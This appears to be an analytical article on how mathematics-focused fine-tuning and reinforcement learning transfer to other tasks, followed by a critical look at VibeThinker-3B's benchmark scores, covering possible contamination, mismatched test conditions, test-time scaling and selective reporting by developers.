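The amount and source of the data matter as well. In Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on 12 general tasks from 33.8% to 43.8%. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did worse. But reinforcement learning had used eight answers per problem, and supervised fine-tuning generalized about as well when it used the same number, about 138,000 in total. Supervised fine-tuning on the best mixture of solutions did better than reinforcement learning, although 90% of those solutions came from the model that reinforcement learning had produced. Supervised fine-tuning could transfer what that model had learned, but the experiment doesn't show that it could have reached the same result without reinforcement learning.

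Three of the 12 tasks (MMLU-Pro, ACPBench and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) account for about 8 points of the 10-point average gain, and the base model had started low on all three. It scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. The model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1% on the same test, which again suggests unreadable answers. Part of the average gain may therefore come from better formatting.

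### What changes inside the models

Shi and colleagues looked for an internal reason why reinforcement learning does less damage. They trained a sparse crosscoder, a small network that describes the internal activity of two models with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has one set of weights for rebuilding the base model's activity and another for the trained model's. The share

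size of trained model's weights / (size of base model's weights + size of trained model's weights)

is 0.5 if both models use the feature equally, near 1 if only the trained model uses it and near 0 if only the base model does.

Most features were close to 0.5 under both methods. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features above 0.8, along with some near 0 that the trained model had largely stopped using. Reinforcement learning produced few at either extreme. The most distinctive features of the supervised model appeared early in training and stayed, while those of the reinforcement learning model kept changing until late. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar pattern.

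To find out which features matter for transfer, they took questions outside mathematics that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right. They then selected the features that were more active in the reinforcement-learning model on all five of their general benchmarks, which left 50 features in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B. Switching these features off made the reinforcement-learning models fail 14% to 46% of the selected questions. Turning them up in the base models let them solve 12.5% to 56% of those questions.

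This is evidence that the features affect the answers, but it doesn't establish that they control general reasoning. The trained model had answered every selected question correctly and the base model had answered them all wrongly, so any disturbance could only lower the trained model's score and raise the base model's. On LogiQA, a four-option test that the researchers had kept out of the selection, turning the features up gave correct answers to 23% to 24% of the questions, about what random guessing would achieve. The 7B model's 56% on SciQ is well above chance. Shi and colleagues report no comparison with an equal number of randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the effect could come from disturbing any features at all.

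Cheng and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the methods a model chooses. Mathematics training can help with another task if it favours a method that task needs, but can hurt if it makes the model less likely to use the right method. Across 16 answers to the same question, Qwen3-14B-Base used an average of 3.24 distinct methods before reinforcement learning and 2.66 afterwards. In one ToolUse example, the base model made a single correct request for facts about axolotls. The trained model made the same request but then invented further steps and repeated the call, so its answer was marked wrong.

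### Which tasks benefit from long reasoning

The choice between long and short solutions also affects transfer. In *Scale or Reason?* (first titled *When Does Reasoning Matter?*), Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one large model answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off. They then trained Qwen2.5 base models on each set of answers. Three language models graded the trained models' responses by their final answers, so strict formatting is a less likely explanation for low scores.

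| Training prompts | Test | 3B, short | 3B, reasoning | 7B, short | 7B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | General, open-ended | 52.2 | 64.7 | 56.4 | 70.4 |
| | General, multiple-choice | 72.0 | 75.6 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| | Mathematics, open-ended | 39.9 | 55.4 | 45.0 | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | General, open-ended | 59.8 | 48.6 | 66.5 | 60.4 |
| | General, multiple-choice | 70.0 | 69.5 | 76.5 | 83.2 |
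| | Mathematics, open-ended | 45.5 | 57.5 | 59.6 | 73.6 |

With general training prompts, reasoning helped open-ended tasks much more than multiple-choice ones, though multiple-choice scores started higher and had less room to improve. With mathematics prompts, reasoning still helped in mathematics but lowered scores on general open-ended tasks, including reading comprehension and IFEval. The loss shrank as model size increased, from 23.6 points at 0.5B to 11.2 at 3B, 6.1 at 7B and 1.6 at 14B. Training on short answers to the same mathematics prompts caused no such loss, so the subject of the training data was not the problem. Small models seem to have trouble learning from mathematics alone when to reason at length and when to answer directly.

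Long reasoning also takes more compute, because the solutions are 5 to 20 times as long. For the same training compute, a larger model trained on short answers usually did at least as well as a smaller one trained on long answers. Developers may be able to combine the two formats, however. When Boizard and colleagues trained models on general prompts with 25% to 50% long answers and the rest short, the models improved in mathematics and still answered briefly.

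## VibeThinker-3B and what one leaderboard score shows

In June 2026, the Chinese company Sina Weibo released VibeThinker-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters that scores 94.3% on AIME 2026. In the paper introducing it, Xu and colleagues list a score of 94.2% for DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters. They made VibeThinker-3B only by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a code model that Alibaba released in 2024.

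The 94.3% score is an average over 64 answers to each of the 30 questions, so random variation between answers adds little error. The lead over DeepSeek V3.2 is about two answers in 1,920. The two models perform about equally well on these questions, but that is weak evidence that they are equally good at mathematics in general.

### How the team trained the model

Xu and colleagues started with existing mathematics questions with trusted answers and programming problems with reliable tests. They rewrote and expanded these questions, for example by combining concepts or changing the constraints. Stronger models, which the paper does not name, then answered each new question several times, and the team treated the most common answer as correct. The team removed solutions with wrong answers or failing code, but kept several different solutions to the same question.

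Supervised fine-tuning had two stages. The team first trained the model for five passes through the full dataset, which also included science, general chat and instruction following, and then for two passes through a harder subset. To choose this subset, they dropped solutions shorter than 5,000 tokens and questions that their earlier model, VibeThinker-1.5B, got right more than twice in eight attempts. In both stages they saved checkpoints, for each subject picked the one that found the largest number of valid solutions, and merged the chosen checkpoints into one model.

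Reinforcement learning followed, in mathematics, then code, then science. The algorithm, MGPO, is a version of GRPO that gives more weight to questions the model gets right about half the time. If p is the share of correct answers in a group, MGPO multiplies each advantage by

w = exp(−γD), with D = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)).

At p = 0.5, D is zero and the weight is 1. With γ = 1, a question the model answers correctly one time in eight gets a weight of 0.73.

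A further round of mathematics training rewarded shorter solutions. If the only two correct answers are 10,000 and 20,000 tokens long, their rewards become 1.2 and 0.8. Wrong answers keep a reward of zero.

The team then collected correct solutions from the mathematics, code and science checkpoints and used them for another round of supervised fine-tuning. They preferred solutions to which the model being trained still assigned fairly low probability, since it had more to learn from those. A final round of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for following instructions.

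This recipe could have taught the model new skills as well as drawing out old ones. Hassid and colleagues showed that enough solutions from large models can teach competition mathematics even to a model with random weights. But Xu and colleagues' results tables don't include Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, so they don't show the size of the gain. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that the paper doesn't include a controlled comparison for every stage. The paper therefore doesn't show how much MGPO, self-distillation or the synthetic questions contributed.

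*Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to produce the smaller VibeThinker-1.5B raised its score from 4.3% to 74.4% on AIME 2025 and from 0.6% to 50.4% on HMMT 2025. The computing cost was about $7,800, excluding the cost of developing the models that wrote the solutions. The score on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, rose from 16.4% to 46.7%. The starting score was below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so part of that gain must have come from answering in a readable form.

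### Results beyond AIME 2026

VibeThinker-3B also did well on other contests, so its AIME 2026 score is unlikely to be the result of luck on a few questions. The table gives single-attempt scores in percent. BruMO is Brown University's math contest, and OJBench is a set of difficult programming-contest problems.

| Benchmark | VibeThinker-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | DeepSeek V3.2 (671B) |
|---|---|---|---|
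| AIME 2025 | 91.4 | 79.8 | 93.1 |
| AIME 2026 | 94.3 | 84.0 | 94.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 89.3 | 73.8 | 90.2 |
| BruMO 2025 | 93.8 | 83.5 | 96.7 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4 | 48.7 | 78.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.2 | 62.0 | 80.8 |
| OJBench | 38.6 | 23.5 | 48.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 70.2 | 76.2 | 82.4 |

The IMO-AnswerBench result is more informative than the AIME 2026 result because IMO-AnswerBench has 400 questions and leaves more room for strong models to differ. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, VibeThinker-3B scored 13 points higher on it than the best other model with up to 14 billion parameters. That gap is far too large to come from the choice of questions.

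Many large models score close to the maximum on AIME 2026. Xu and colleagues list scores for nine top-tier models, ranging from 89.8% to 95.8%, a difference of less than two questions. The same nine models score between 66.3% and 83.8% on IMO-AnswerBench. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 2.6 points lower than VibeThinker-3B on AIME 2026 but higher on every other mathematics, programming and science test in the comparison.

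AIME has since become even less useful for separating strong models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists three large models with AIME 2026 scores between 97.1% and 99.2%. The same three models score between 5.4% and 20.9% on CritPt, a test of research-level physics. A small model that matches large models on AIME 2026 may still be far behind them on harder problems.

### Thirty-two new programming problems

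Xu and colleagues also tested VibeThinker-3B on eight contests that LeetCode, a website for programming practice, held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. The model wrote Python programs without any chance to correct them, and 123 of its 128 submissions passed all the hidden tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had 122 passing submissions and Claude Opus 4.6 had 111.

Each contest had four problems and the model tried each problem four times, so the test's 128 submissions cover only 32 distinct problems. The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* mistakenly describes the submissions as 128 problems. Four of the model's five failures came in one contest, where seven of the other 13 models also passed exactly 12 of 16 submissions. All eight models probably failed the same hard problem on all four attempts. If so, the standard error of the 96.1% score is about 3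 points, nearly twice what it would be for 128 separate problems.

These problems were also easy for the best models. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all 128 submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 127, so the contests could not show how far ahead of VibeThinker-3B those models might be. VibeThinker-3B trails larger models on OJBench, which is harder. DeepSeek V3.2 leads it there by almost 10 points, but by less than 1 point on LiveCodeBench.

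The LeetCode result is still good evidence of real programming skill, at least on problems in this familiar format. The Decoder reports that the contests took place after training ended. Xu and colleagues don't say when training ended, but the last contest was only 15 days before the date on their paper. Recall is therefore unlikely to explain success on all eight contests.

### Could the model have seen the AIME questions?

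For mathematics, the dates are weaker evidence that the model wasn't trained on the test questions. According to *The Price of Thinking* (2026), AIME 2026 took place in February, four months before Xu and colleagues finished their paper. The team was probably still training the model after the questions appeared online. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B is too old to have been trained on them, but the data used to fine-tune it could have included them.

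Xu and colleagues say they removed training examples that shared word sequences (n-grams) with the evaluation sets. They also mention strict decontamination for reinforcement learning, but describe no other method. N-gram filters missed most reworded questions in Olmo 3's data, and VibeThinker's developers reworded questions deliberately. If a test question had been among the questions they started with, its reworded versions could easily have passed the filter.

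Outside researchers can't search the data for such questions. On the model's Hugging Face page, WeiboAI says that the sources were public datasets and that it has no fixed date for releasing its data recipes or reinforcement learning code. When a user there asked why the model identifies itself as DeepSeek, WeiboAI replied that some of the mathematics solutions came from open internet data of mixed origin. DeepSeek's models may therefore have written part of the training data, but that wouldn't tell us whether the data contained test questions.

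The team had defended VibeThinker-1.5B against a similar objection. In the 2025 paper, Xu and colleagues point out that Alibaba released the base model in September 2024, before AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. This rules out recall from pretraining but not from the team's later fine-tuning, because the paper is dated nine months after both contests. They also argue that models built on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B often score below 20% on AIME 2024, so the base model probably had not seen that contest. A low score is weak evidence of this, because a model may have memorized a question without its answer. Wu and colleagues also found signs of recall for that contest in the 7B version.

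*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes two ways a benchmark score can mislead. "Benchleaking" means that test questions entered the training data. "Benchmaxxing" means that developers trained towards a benchmark, perhaps with similar synthetic questions, without using the test itself.

The paper's tests of four base models show how much leaked questions can distort a ranking. Given a few solved examples and a question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test. It reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K's test items with their answers, but none from MATH-500. Marking every reproduced item wrong lowered its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6% and moved it from first place to last. This adjustment is severe because the model could probably have solved some of those questions without having seen them.

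The paper did not test VibeThinker-3B, and there is no direct evidence that the model's training data contained AIME 2026 questions. If recall were the main cause of its strong results on five mathematics tests, questions from all five would have to have leaked. Training on many variations of competition questions is a more plausible reason for caution, because it could raise scores on every contest of this type without producing a broader skill. Testing the model on altered AIME 2026 questions and on contests held after June 2026 would help to check this.

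### Scores from different test conditions

Xu and colleagues ran VibeThinker-3B themselves but took the competing models' scores from elsewhere, so the prompts, answer limits or grading programs may have differed between models.

Qwen3.5-4B's scores show how much this can matter. Xu and colleagues list 84.0% for it on AIME 2026, while *Think Twice* (2026), a report on another family of small models, gives 73.3%. Both scores are for the same 30 questions, and the 10.7-point difference is as large as VibeThinker-3B's lead over Qwen3.5-4B. The gap is wider on HMMT 2025, where Xu and colleagues list 73.8% and *Think Twice* gives 36.3% for the February contest and 39.6% for the November one.

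The two papers report nearly the same AIME 2026 score for SmolLM3, another small model (41.0% and 40.8%), so neither paper's test conditions were harsher for every model. A shorter limit on answers could explain the pattern, because it would hurt only models that reason at great length. A limit below the 60,000 to 100,000 tokens that WeiboAI recommends for difficult problems could also make VibeThinker-3B look much weaker.

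These differences don't necessarily favour VibeThinker-3B. If the lower score for Qwen3.5-4B is the fairer one, VibeThinker-3B's lead on AIME 2026 is about 21 points instead of 10. But VibeThinker-3B's score is so close to DeepSeek V3.2's that comparing them requires running both models under the same conditions.

### The 97.1% score

Xu and colleagues also report 97.1% on AIME 2026 with a method called Claim-Level Reliability Assessment (CLR). This is a form of test-time scaling, which means spending more computation on each question without changing the model. VibeThinker-3B writes 32 solutions to a question and extracts five important claims from each. It then checks the claims itself and marks each one as valid or not. If v of the five claims pass, the solution gets a weight of

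r = (v/5)⁵.

CLR adds up the weights of the solutions that share an answer and chooses the answer with the highest total. A solution with five valid claims has a weight of 1, but one failed claim reduces the weight to 0.33. If ten solutions with one failed claim each give the answer 35, and four solutions with no failed claims give 36, the totals are 3.3 and 4. CLR therefore chooses 36, whereas majority voting would choose 35.

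Unlike pass@32, CLR needs no answer key, so people could use it on questions they can't answer themselves. But the 97.1% score comes from a procedure that uses at least 32 solutions per question, so it isn't comparable with another model's single-attempt score. Xu and colleagues list the CLR score on a separate line, and Raschka recommends keeping the two kinds of score separate.

A fair comparison would give DeepSeek V3.2 the same 32 attempts. It would also help to know what VibeThinker-3B's 32 solutions would score with majority voting alone. The results tables contain neither figure. The improvement on AIME 2026 is only 2.8 points, or less than one question. On IMO-AnswerBench, where the model had more room to improve, CLR raised the score by 4.2 points to 80.6%.

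A similar comparison caused a dispute in 2025 over K2-Think, a 32B reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, which runs *MathArena*, objected that K2-Think's developers had picked the best of three answers, with help from an outside model, and compared the results with other models' single answers. The lab also found that K2-Think's training data included at least 87 of the 173 problems from one of the mathematics tests. K2-Think did worse than OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS-20B when the lab tested both under the same conditions. It was still capable, but less so than its published scores had suggested.

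### Choosing which results to publish

A score can also mislead when developers leave out other results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. It reported that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

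If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above the true level. A reader who sees only that score cannot correct for the selection. Retesting the chosen version on new questions would remove this bias.

Developers of a mathematics model can do something similar by comparing many checkpoints on the AIME and releasing the best one. Averaging 64 answers per question doesn't prevent them from choosing a checkpoint that happens to suit those 30 questions. Xu and colleagues did choose checkpoints by score, but they say they used separate sets of probing questions. For VibeThinker-1.5B, a language model wrote these questions. Nothing in the papers suggests that the team selected models by their test scores, but the papers don't say how many complete versions the team trained and evaluated.

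Publishing results from many benchmarks reduces this problem, since a version chosen to do well on one contest is less likely to be the best on the others. Xu and colleagues deserve some credit for including GPQA-Diamond, on which VibeThinker-3B trails Qwen3.5-4B by 6 points. Readers who saw only the AIME 2026 scores would conclude that VibeThinker-3B is the better model, but someone with science questions might prefer Qwen3.5-4B.

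### Does reasoning need fewer parameters than knowledge?

Xu and colleagues explain this contrast with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They argue that reasoning on problems with checkable answers depends on a few reusable operations, such as searching for a solution, applying constraints and correcting errors. A small model can store these compactly, but broad knowledge consists of many separate facts, so it needs many parameters. On this view, small models could match large ones in contest mathematics but still trail them in general knowledge.

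The hypothesis fits VibeThinker-3B's scores, but the scores of other models in the comparison fit it less well. Qwen3.5-4B scores 76.2% on GPQA-Diamond, slightly above the 75.0% of GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters. Microsoft's Phi4-Reasoning-Plus, with 14 billion, scores 81.9%, about the same as the 560-billion-parameter LongCat Flash. Training data and methods clearly affect scores on this test, as does size. VibeThinker-3B's lower score may be partly due to its base model, which Alibaba specialised for code.

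GPQA-Diamond tests reasoning as well as stored knowledge. One way to separate the two would be to give models the relevant facts in the prompt. If VibeThinker-3B then caught up with larger models, missing knowledge would explain the gap. If it stayed behind, the gap would be at least partly due to its reasoning.

Comparing the two VibeThinker models doesn't settle the question either. Going from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters came with a larger gain on the knowledge-heavy GPQA-Diamond (23.5 points) than on AIME 2025 (17.0 points). But the AIME score had less room to rise, and the team also changed the base model and the training recipe.

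A better experiment would train models of several sizes on the same data with the same recipe, then test them on new reasoning problems and on factual questions. If the hypothesis is right, reasoning scores would level off at a small size while factual scores kept rising. The reasoning problems would need to be hard, because scores on an easy test level off whatever the model's capacity. They should also include unfamiliar kinds of problem, because success on contest questions alone could mean only that a small model can store the methods used in those contests, not reasoning in general.
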